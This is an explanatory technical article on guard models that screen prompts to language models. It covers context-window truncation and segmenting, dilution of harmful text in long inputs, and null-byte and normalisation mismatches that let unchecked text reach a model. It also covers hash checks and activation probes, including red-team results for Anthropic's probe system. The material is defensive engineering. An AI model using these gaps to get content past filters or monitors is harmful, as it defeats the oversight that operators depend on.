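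Researchers disagree about the typical context window of guard models. In *Prompt Overflow*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put it at 512 tokens for most current models, while *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard model, gives 1,024 or 2,048. Some guards built from larger language models accept much more.

A guard with a 512-token window can't read a 2,000-token prompt, about three pages of text, all at once. The operator can have the software shorten the prompt to fit, inspect it in segments or refuse it, or can switch to a guard with a longer window.

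### Cutting the prompt

If the software keeps only the first 512 tokens of a 2,000-token prompt, the guard reads 25.6 per cent of it, and the other 1,488 tokens reach the model uninspected. In the earlier notation, F(x) is the first 512 tokens and M(x) is all 2,000. If the guard allows one prompt, it therefore allows every prompt that begins with the same 512 tokens, much as a filter that stops at a null allows every string with the same text before the null.

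Cutting the prompt takes little compute, since the guard runs only once however long the prompt is. The software could also keep the last 512 tokens, so the guard reads the newest part of a conversation but misses the beginning. *HaloGuard 1.0* rejects both versions because each leaves part of the prompt unchecked.

The effect of a cut depends on where the important text is. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a guardrail that compares each text with 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples. Part of it relies on MiniLM, a small separate model that reads at most 256 tokens. In one test, the guardrail had to judge whether an answer agreed with a source passage, and the passage came first in every input. In all inputs over 1,000 tokens, the cut removed both the question and the answer, so MiniLM received only text from the passage.

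With MiniLM, scores on inputs too long for it to read in full were no better than chance. Scores were hardly better on inputs short enough to fit, so truncation was not the only problem. Replacing MiniLM with a model that reads up to 32,768 tokens did not help. Ronchetti concludes that this kind of model cannot capture whether an answer follows from a passage.

In a second test, on harmful content, the cut did little damage. MiniLM scored between 0.76 and 0.81 on long prompts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The harmful topic ran throughout these prompts, and the first, middle and last 256 tokens were about equally informative. An operator can't count on this with real messages, where a long harmless document may come before a single harmful request.

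An operator may also cut text without having decided to. Google Cloud's *TextEmbeddingPredictionParams* describes a service that silently shortens over-long input unless the developer turns this off. Hugging Face's *text-embeddings-inference documentation* lists a similar option for a program that runs models. In February 2026 a developer, alvarobartt, turned that option on by default so that fewer models would fail to start with the standard settings. Both products are embedding tools, not safety filters, but a guardrail that relies on an embedding model, as Ronchetti's does, could inherit such a default.

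### Reading it in segments

Meta advises developers to split longer prompts into segments and scan them in parallel. For example, if a 2,000-token prompt is split into 512-token segments without overlap, the first three segments cover tokens 1 to 1,536 and a fourth covers the remaining 464.

The weakness of this arrangement is that a boundary can fall in the middle of a sentence. Overlapping windows reduce the problem. With an overlap of 128 tokens, each window starts 384 tokens after the previous one, so four windows reach only token 1,664 and the prompt needs a fifth. For a prompt of L tokens, a window of W and an overlap of o, where L is larger than W, the number of windows is

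n = 1 + (L − W) / (W − o), with the fraction rounded up.

In this example, the number of windows is 1 + 1,488 / 384 = 4.875, which rounds up to 5. With this overlap, any passage of up to 129 tokens lies entirely within at least one window. A longer passage may be split between windows.

| Treatment of the 2,000-token prompt | Windows | Share of the prompt inspected | Tokens read, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
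| Cut at 512 tokens | 1 | 25.6% | 512 |
| Segments without overlap | 4 | 100% | 2,000 |
| Segments with an overlap of 128 | 5 | 100% | 2,512 |
| Segments with an overlap of 256 | 7 | 100% | 3,536 |

The last row uses the default overlap from F5's *Prompt Guard*, which documents an experimental filter for a network product. F5 warns that a large overlap makes the model process the same tokens repeatedly and may not improve the results, while a small overlap can lose context at the edges.

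(Some guards have slightly less room than their window suggests. *SusFactor*, the documentation of a classifier from the security vendor 0DIN, reserves two of its 512 places for special tokens and leaves 510 for text. With 510, a cut would leave 25.5 per cent of the prompt inspected, and the numbers of windows in the table would stay the same.)

The larger Prompt Guard model takes at most 462 milliseconds to process five windows one after another. Processing them in parallel is faster but needs more memory. *HaloGuard 1.0* also uses overlapping windows, but mainly for monitoring that doesn't delay the reply. In its example, a 10,000-token input takes about four passes, with 4,096-token windows that start every 2,048 tokens.

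The software then has to combine the verdicts on each segment into one. SusFactor flags the whole input if it flags any segment. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt guard utils.PromptGuard* describes an equivalent rule for scores, taking the highest one.

This rule raises the number of false alarms, because each extra segment can trigger one. Meta reports that the larger Prompt Guard model catches 97.5 per cent of English attacks at a setting where it wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless texts. If each of five segments had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance for the whole prompt would be 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because segments of the same document are not independent.

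Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured the effect on six guard models. For harmless texts of 1,024 words, the average false-alarm rate was 17 per cent with two segments and 31 per cent with sixteen. At 32,768 words, it was 35 per cent with 64 segments and 75 per cent with 512. The rates may be higher on ordinary documents, because most of each test text was padding from Wikipedia, and the researchers had already discarded every piece of padding that any of a set of guard models flagged.

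### Full coverage and a full reading

Even if the segments cover every token, the guard scores each one separately and takes the highest score, so it can miss a request that is harmful only when the segments are read together.

Suppose a school offers a homework assistant, and its filter should block questions from a test that is still in progress. A student pastes in a test paper. The cover page, in the first segment, gives today's date and an end time of noon. The student's request for help with question 9, which is about photosynthesis, is in the fourth segment. Each passage is harmless by itself, and only the two together show that the filter should block the prompt. An overlap of 128 tokens between segments doesn't help, because more than a thousand tokens separate the two passages.

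A guard that reads only part of a prompt can also flag harmless text. If the first segment introduces a scene from a play and a character makes a threat in the third, a guard that reads the third segment alone may flag the threat as real.

Segmenting therefore works only if at least one segment contains enough evidence by itself. Prompt Guard looks for attempts to override instructions, and a single segment often contains enough evidence of these because many fit in a sentence. It is less likely to show that a prompt breaks a rule about the purpose of a whole conversation. Zhou and colleagues found that the mismatch between a guard's small window and the model's large one weakens guardrails.

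The guard could read a summary of the whole prompt in one pass, but *HaloGuard 1.0* points out that the summary could leave out the detail that matters.

### A guard with a longer window

A guard that accepts 2,000 tokens can read the test paper in one pass and connect the cover page with the request. This takes more computation than reading four separate segments, because comparing every token with every other takes 4 million comparisons for the full prompt and only about 1 million for the segments. Guards with long windows also tend to be larger models, which need more computation for every message, including short ones.

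A longer window also doesn't ensure that the guard classifies a prompt correctly. Chen and colleagues placed short harmful and harmless samples in neutral text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 13 guard models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting. On average, the guards caught 76 per cent of the harmful samples at the shortest length and 25 per cent at the longest. The average had already dropped by about 12 percentage points at 1,024 words. Results varied widely, and the best guard at the longest length still caught 69 per cent.

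To test whether length itself was the cause, the researchers filled other texts entirely with copies of the harmful sample. Detection then fell only from 85 to 68 per cent, so most of the loss came from dilution, the harmful part's smaller share of the text. Measurements inside six of the guards fit this explanation, since the harmful passage had less weight at the token that determines the verdict as the neutral text grew. The texts were artificial, but six guards showed similar declines when the researchers used real conversations, computer code or Chinese text as padding.

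At the longest prompt length, four guard models also gave answers that the software could not interpret, in 6.5 to 39.7 per cent of cases. Operators have to decide in advance how to handle such answers. SusFactor rejects the input when the score is missing, which is the safer choice for a filter.

Dilution is a reason to split a text even when it fits the window. In Chen and colleagues' method, the guard reads the whole text first, and the software splits it only if the guard finds nothing wrong, using a segment length chosen for texts of that size. On six guards, this raised the average F1 score, which reflects both missed harm and false alarms, from 65 to 82 out of 100. But the false-alarm rate rose from 17 to 29 per cent, and the guards processed about twice as many tokens for texts of 1,024 words and almost three times as many for texts of 32,768.

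For the homework assistant, this combination is probably better than either method alone, because the full reading can connect distant passages and checking segments can catch a short passage that the full reading missed. A service that can't tolerate many false alarms might still prefer the full reading alone.

### Refusing long input

The operator can also reject any prompt that is too long for the guard. A forum post by michael-newsrx-com shows an example from an embedding model, where the server returned an error that gave the 512-token limit and the input's length of 785 tokens. The user then knows what went wrong and can shorten the text.

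If the limit applies to everything the model receives, the guard reads every accepted prompt in full. Such a limit suits a search box or a short form, but it would make a document assistant nearly useless, since even a two-page letter can exceed 512 tokens.

Limiting the length of each message does not limit the length of the conversation. Ten accepted messages of 400 tokens give the model 4,000 tokens to read at once. A guard that checks those messages one at a time has the same problem as one that checks a prompt in segments, because it never reads all the text together.

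### A window limit compared with a null byte

A guard model's small window and a null byte can both leave the end of a prompt uninspected, but an operator can more easily predict the gap from a small window. Meta publishes Prompt Guard's limit, so anyone with the tokenizer can count a prompt's tokens and calculate the uninspected share before sending it. The cutoff falls at the same place every time, so an operator can also find it by testing a long harmless text.

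A cut at a null byte is a side effect of two programs representing text differently. It falls wherever the null is, so a model card can't list its position. An operator could test a system with thousands of ordinary prompts of any length without triggering it. But long prompts are common and nulls are rare, so an unhandled window limit probably leaves far more text uninspected.

Operators can't always rely on published limits alone, either. SusFactor's documentation gives exact segment sizes for the local version, but 0DIN doesn't publish them for its hosted version, and the two versions can give different results on very long inputs. F5's filter skips the operator's instructions and the model's earlier replies by default, so it may inspect only part of a conversation even when the whole conversation fits in its window.

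A record of how much text the guard inspected would reveal both kinds of cut. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, already has fields for this. Its *ApplyGuardrail* response includes the verdict and two numbers defined in *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage*, the count of characters the guardrail covered and the total. For the 2,000-token prompt, a similar record in tokens would show 512 of 2,000. For the sentence about the cat, a filter that stopped at the null would have inspected 14 of 34 characters.

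The total has to come from the text sent to the model. If the filter's software counted it after a null byte had cut the filter's copy short, the record would show 14 of 14 and look complete. When segments overlap, the software must also count each token only once. Otherwise the five segments add up to 2,512 tokens, and a missing segment could go unnoticed because the other four would still add up to at least 2,000.

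## Ways to make the filter and the model read the same text

A coverage record can show that a filter missed part of a message, but only after the mismatch has happened. The simplest way to prevent a mismatch at a null byte is to reject any text that contains one.

### Refusing the null

MQTT, a protocol for passing messages between sensors, phones and other devices through a server, has such a rule. Version 5.0, which the standards body OASIS published in March 2019, bans the null character from text fields, such as the topic name attached to a message. Each text field begins with a two-byte length, so programs don't need a null to mark its end. The ban is presumably there to protect software that later copies the field into a C string. A packet with a null in a text field counts as malformed, and a server that detects one must close the connection.

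An earlier draft had the same ban, and Kemper, an architect at the software company TIBCO, objected to it in May 2014. In *Public review comments for mqtt-v3.1.1-csprd02*, Kemper pointed out that servers would have to scan every string in every packet, even though each string already had a length, and suggested changing "must" to "should" for speed. Coppen, in *Explore the downgrade of MUST level requirements to check UTF-8 encodings*, put the question to the standard's committee, which decided that the server must check and the client should. The delay hardly matters for a chat message, because scanning a few thousand bytes takes microseconds, while a small guard model needs tens of milliseconds.

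A ban only helps if programs enforce it. NVD's *CVE-2026-76816 Detail* (2026), published on 24 August, describes a flaw in the part of the network library Netty that builds MQTT packets. The code did not check client identifiers, usernames or topic names, so an application that took these from user input could send packets that the standard forbids. If a topic name consisted of "garden", a null and "/soil", a server that went by the string's length would use all 12 bytes as the topic, while one that used C strings would stop at the null and route the message to "garden". A server that followed the standard would close the connection, which may be why the flaw has a low severity score of 3.5.

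Netty 4.1.137 and 4.2.17 fixed the flaw. According to another record under MITRE's CWE-626, they also added missing checks to Netty's code for SOCKS, a proxy protocol. SOCKS version 4 marks the end of a user ID with a null byte, so an ID that contains one can't be encoded correctly and must be refused.

A chat application should refuse a message containing a null before saving it to the conversation history. If the application saved the message and a later component refused it, every new question would fail too, because the application sends the history with each request. MQTT can have a similar problem because it makes the check for control characters other than null optional. OASIS warns that if the server forwards a topic name with such a character and a subscriber's software rejects it, the subscriber closes its connection. The server may then send the message again and cause another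 disconnection.

The PostgreSQL database checks for nulls early in one JSON type and late in another. According to PostgreSQL's *Character Types*, its text types cannot store a null in any character set. Its `jsonb` type decodes JSON on arrival and rejects the escape `\u0000`. Its `json` type keeps the text as sent, so it accepts the escape and raises an error only when a query decodes it. In *why are null bytes allowed in JSON columns?*, Alt showed how one stored row containing the escape made a search fail, and argued that `json` should also reject the escape on arrival.

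### When refusal harms legitimate input

The null is a valid Unicode character, and some users want to store it. Byrne (2017), in *Support for \u0000?*, asked PostgreSQL's developers whether they planned to allow this. Tom Lane, one of the main developers, replied that it was "basically never going to happen". Lane explained that the text type could easily store a null, but PostgreSQL's internal functions pass text to one another as C strings, and changing them would affect every data type.

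Cornell (2020), in *Null Characters*, argued that PostgreSQL should still allow nulls in text. Most modern software stores string lengths, so nulls can turn up in text, usually through a bug, and a database that rejects them leaves every application to handle them. An application can delete or replace the nulls, or it can store the text as plain bytes and lose text search and other features. Cornell also credited PostgreSQL with raising a clear error where most C software would cut the text short.

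If an application rejects text containing null bytes, the person most likely to be affected is someone who pastes in a long report with a stray null from a faulty file conversion. The null is invisible, so an error message that only calls the text invalid doesn't help. The application should give the position of the null or offer to replace it. Rejecting nulls suits a chatbot better than a tool for examining raw files, where nulls are part of the data. Such a tool could replace each null with a visible code before passing the text to both the filter and the model.

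An operator also has to decide which other characters to refuse. Bray and Hoffman, in *RFC 9839*, an internet standards document from August 2025, define a class of "problematic" code points that can never represent useful text. By their definitions there are 2,176 of these, about 0.2 per cent of all the numbers Unicode can assign. The null is one of 62 "legacy controls", and programming errors easily produce it because its number is zero. The document names three sets of permitted characters for other standards to refer to:

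| Set | Null | Other legacy controls | Zero-width non-joiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode Scalars | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| XML Characters | Excluded | Some excluded | Allowed |
| Unicode Assignables | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |

Requiring well-formed UTF-8 does not exclude nulls, because UTF-8 can encode every Unicode scalar value, including null. Unicode Assignables, the strictest set, excludes nulls but still permits the zero-width non-joiner, which Persian spelling needs and the BERT normaliser deletes. This set is probably the best default for a chat service. Its restriction applies to the decoded text, so writing a null as an escape does not get around it.

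Bray and Hoffman consider it reasonable to reject a text that contains problematic characters or to replace those characters with a placeholder. They describe silently deleting an ill-formed part of a string as a known security risk. That warning does not strictly cover the null, which is well-formed, but deleting a null can also change what a text means.

### Normalising before the check

An operator who replaces or deletes characters has to do so before the filter reads the text. SEI CERT's *IDS11-J. Perform any string modifications before validation*, a Java coding rule from Carnegie Mellon University, assigns violations the highest priority level because changing a string after validation can let input get past the check. OpenSSF's *Canonicalize Input Before Validating* is a similar rule for Python.

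Suppose a lost-pet service has a chatbot, and its staff want to answer personally whenever an owner writes that a pet is "nowhere". A filter looks for that word. The service also deletes nulls. An owner sends the earlier sentence about the cat, with a null between "now" and "here":

| Step | Inspect, then normalise | Normalise, then inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The filter reads "now", a null and "here", and allows the message | The normaliser deletes the null, which leaves "nowhere" |
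| 2 | The normaliser deletes the null, which leaves "nowhere" | The filter finds "nowhere" and alerts the staff |
| 3 | The chatbot answers a message that the staff wanted | The staff answer the message |

If the filter runs before the normaliser N, the filter reads the original input x and the model reads N(x), so the verdict is about a text that the model never receives. Running N first means that both read N(x).

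The second order ensures that the filter and the staff read the same text, but here that text is wrong, since the owner probably meant that the cat is "now here" in the garden. Cornell suggests replacing the null with Unicode's replacement character, which would keep the words apart for most readers. But the BERT normaliser also deletes that character, so a guard model that uses it would still read "nowhere". Replacing the null with a space can split a word, so no replacement is right for every message, which is a reason to refuse the text and ask the user to correct it.

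The application also has to discard the original and use the normalised text everywhere, including in the saved conversation. Otherwise the next request could reintroduce the null byte.

The earlier advice to decode only once, which GCVE's *CWE-180* also gives, applies here. Suppose a programming student asks a chatbot what `\u0000` means. JSON escapes a backslash by doubling it, so the question is sent with `\\u0000`, and decoding it once restores the six characters the student typed. If another component decoded the text again after the check, those six characters would become a real null.

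### Characters that look alike

Some filters go further and convert look-alike characters to a single form. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a", so a word list can miss a word that contains the wrong one. The Python library translit has a function for this, but according to its documentation, the function damages ordinary text in other scripts. It turns "Москва", the Russian for Moscow, into "mocĸвa", a meaningless mix of Latin and Cyrillic letters. Another common method drops every non-ASCII character, which reduces the Russian for "hello world" to a single space.

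translit's documentation therefore advises developers to use the folded text only for comparison with a list and never to send it to the model. This conflicts with the plan of sending one normalised text to both. An operator can resolve the conflict by dividing the work. A light normalisation, which changes only characters that carry no meaning, produces the text for both the filter and the model. The filter then makes a folded copy for its word list. The word list still works for Russian if the operator folds its entries in the same way, because the same word then takes the same odd form on both sides. A trained classifier should receive the unfolded text, since it probably learned Russian from normal spelling.

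Folding can also damage English text. translit leaves digits alone because changing them to similar letters would corrupt version numbers and quantities.

### Comparing lengths and hashes

Even if both copies start out the same, later code can shorten one of them. A program can reduce this risk by passing the length along with the text, as llama.cpp has done since its repair, but the length has to be correct. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-10543* describes a flaw in Eclipse Paho, an MQTT library that wrote the length of any string into MQTT's two-byte field without checking that it fitted. Two bytes can hold values only up to 65,535, so a string of 65,540 bytes would get a stated length of 4, and the receiver would read the other 65,536 bytes as part of whatever came next.

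Comparing text lengths can catch mismatches between what the filter and the model read. The filter reports the length of the text it inspected, and software next to the model's tokenizer measures the text that arrived there. If the lengths differ, the application stops the request. PHP has used a similar test for file names since 2010. Both lengths must be in the same unit, because "Москва" is 6 characters but 12 bytes in UTF-8.

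A comparison of lengths misses any change that keeps the length the same. A hash, a short code that a program calculates from a whole text, changes with practically any edit. OASIS mentions that applications can put hashes in their MQTT messages to protect the content in transit and in storage, though the standard does not require it. For the 34-character sentence about the cat, the two methods compare as follows:

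| Change to the filter's copy | Its length | Length comparison | Hash comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut at the null | 14 | Stops the request | Stops the request |
| Null deleted | 33 | Stops the request | Stops the request |
| Null replaced with a space | 34 | Allows it | Stops the request |
| Capital letter made small | 34 | Allows it | Stops the request |

The last row is a false alarm, since many classifiers normally lowercase text. The filter's software can avoid it by calculating the hash before the classifier's normaliser runs, but then the hash can't reveal a later cut, such as one at the limit of the guard's context window. Hugging Face's tokenizers record each token's position in the text, so the software can detect missing text by checking whether the last token reaches the end.

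The hash also has to be computed from the text that the classifier receives. If the filter's software hashed the full request and then passed the text on as a C string, the two hashes would match and the cut would go unnoticed. The same applies on the model's side. In the llama.cpp bug, the prompt was cut off inside the last library before the tokenizer, so a comparison in the application would have found two complete copies.

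An operator who rents a model from another company can't measure the text that reaches the model's tokenizer. Many such services report how many input tokens they processed, which allows a rough check. If the service reports five tokens for a prompt of several hundred words, most of the prompt never reached the model.

Calculating a hash takes far less than a millisecond for a normal prompt. The larger problem is that harmless differences would also block requests. If a program changes line endings, for example, the check would stop every request that contains one. It is sensible to log mismatches for a while before blocking requests because of them.

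### A check inside the model

All of these methods try to keep two copies of a text the same, but a check inside the protected model needs only one copy. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer calculates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Developers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise harmful content from these activations.

In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) describe a filter that uses activations from Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, which they tested in September. The filter is a six-layer probe that classifies each prompt as harmful or harmless from the final layer's 4,096 activations for the prompt's last token. These activations can reflect the whole prompt because the model calculates them from that token and all the tokens before it. They put the probe's size at 12.6 million parameters, 0.16 per cent of the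 main model's, but the layer sizes they list add up to about 13.9 million.

The probe's F1 score was 99.1 out of 100 on the WildJailbreak data set, 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on AEGIS 2.0. On AEGIS, the best guard model in the comparison, with 7 billion parameters, scored 81.9. On BeaverTails, four of the six larger models beat the probe, and the best scored 89.9. The probe ran in under a millisecond, while the model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to produce its answer.

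The 99.1 figure is less impressive than it looks because Khatri and colleagues used only the plain prompts in WildJailbreak, not those written to disguise their purpose. They also appear to have trained the probe on each data set before testing it there, an advantage some of the guard models lacked. They tested only one model and left resistance to deliberate attacks for later work.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

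Anthropic tested a probe against people who were trying to defeat it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that protects its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For token t the score is

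z = W · a + b

where a is the list of activations at that token, W the list of weights and b a constant. A higher score means that the text is more likely to be harmful. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe that processes every token can still suffer from the dilution that Chen and colleagues measured in guard models, depending on how it combines the tokens' scores. The basic linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a comparison of designs for Google's model, averages the scores over the whole text. Suppose 20 consecutive tokens in a 2,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1. The average is −0.94, so the prompt looks harmless. During training, Cunningham and colleagues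 averaged over only 16 tokens at a time, and at least one such stretch in this prompt would score 5. In use, their probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

Anthropic's probe checks every conversation while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the conversation. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a trial on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal.

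Cunningham and colleagues compared it with three other designs. They invited people to find a method that made the protected model answer eight test questions about such weapons. They counted a method as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
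|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of question and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, probe and classifier if needed | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first system also had a mismatch, because one of its classifiers evaluated the answer without the question needed to interpret it. Evaluating the question and answer together roughly halved the rate of vulnerabilities, although two vulnerabilities is a small number for calculating a rate.

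The clearest result for the probe is that it uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single classifier. The evidence that it is also safer is weaker. Researchers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but the third system's rate would have produced only 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be luck. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. The new system refused slightly more real traffic than the second and third.

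On a fixed set of about 7,000 conversations from earlier tests, the probe and a separate classifier did better together than either did alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. This is a good reason to keep a separate classifier, but doing so brings back a second copy of the text, so an operator with a similar system would still have to make sure the classifier gets the whole conversation.

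### What a probe cannot recover

A probe has no tokenizer or context window of its own, so no code can truncate its input without also truncating the model's. This prevents mismatches in which the filter doesn't receive text that the model does.

A probe can't restore text that disappeared before tokenization. In the llama.cpp example, the model received 18 of the conversation's 71 bytes, and a probe would have worked from the same 18. Its result would have applied to the text the model read, but nothing in the activations would have shown that the user had also asked about ferns. Only a comparison with the original message could show that. The probe also depends on what the model has learned. If nulls were very rare in a model's training data, its activations around one may be unusual, and neither Khatri and colleagues nor Cunningham and colleagues report a test with nulls.

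A probe needs access to the model's activations. Khatri and colleagues had it because Meta publishes LLaMA's parameters, and Anthropic has it because it runs its own models. A company that rents a model usually gets only the text of the answers. A probe's weights also fit only one model, so a developer has to train a new probe when the model changes.

The provider of a rented model may run probes, but it will choose what they detect. Anthropic's probe detects help with weapons, and would not stop a homework assistant from answering questions on a test in progress. A school that wanted to block those answers would need its own filter, which would read a separate copy of each message.
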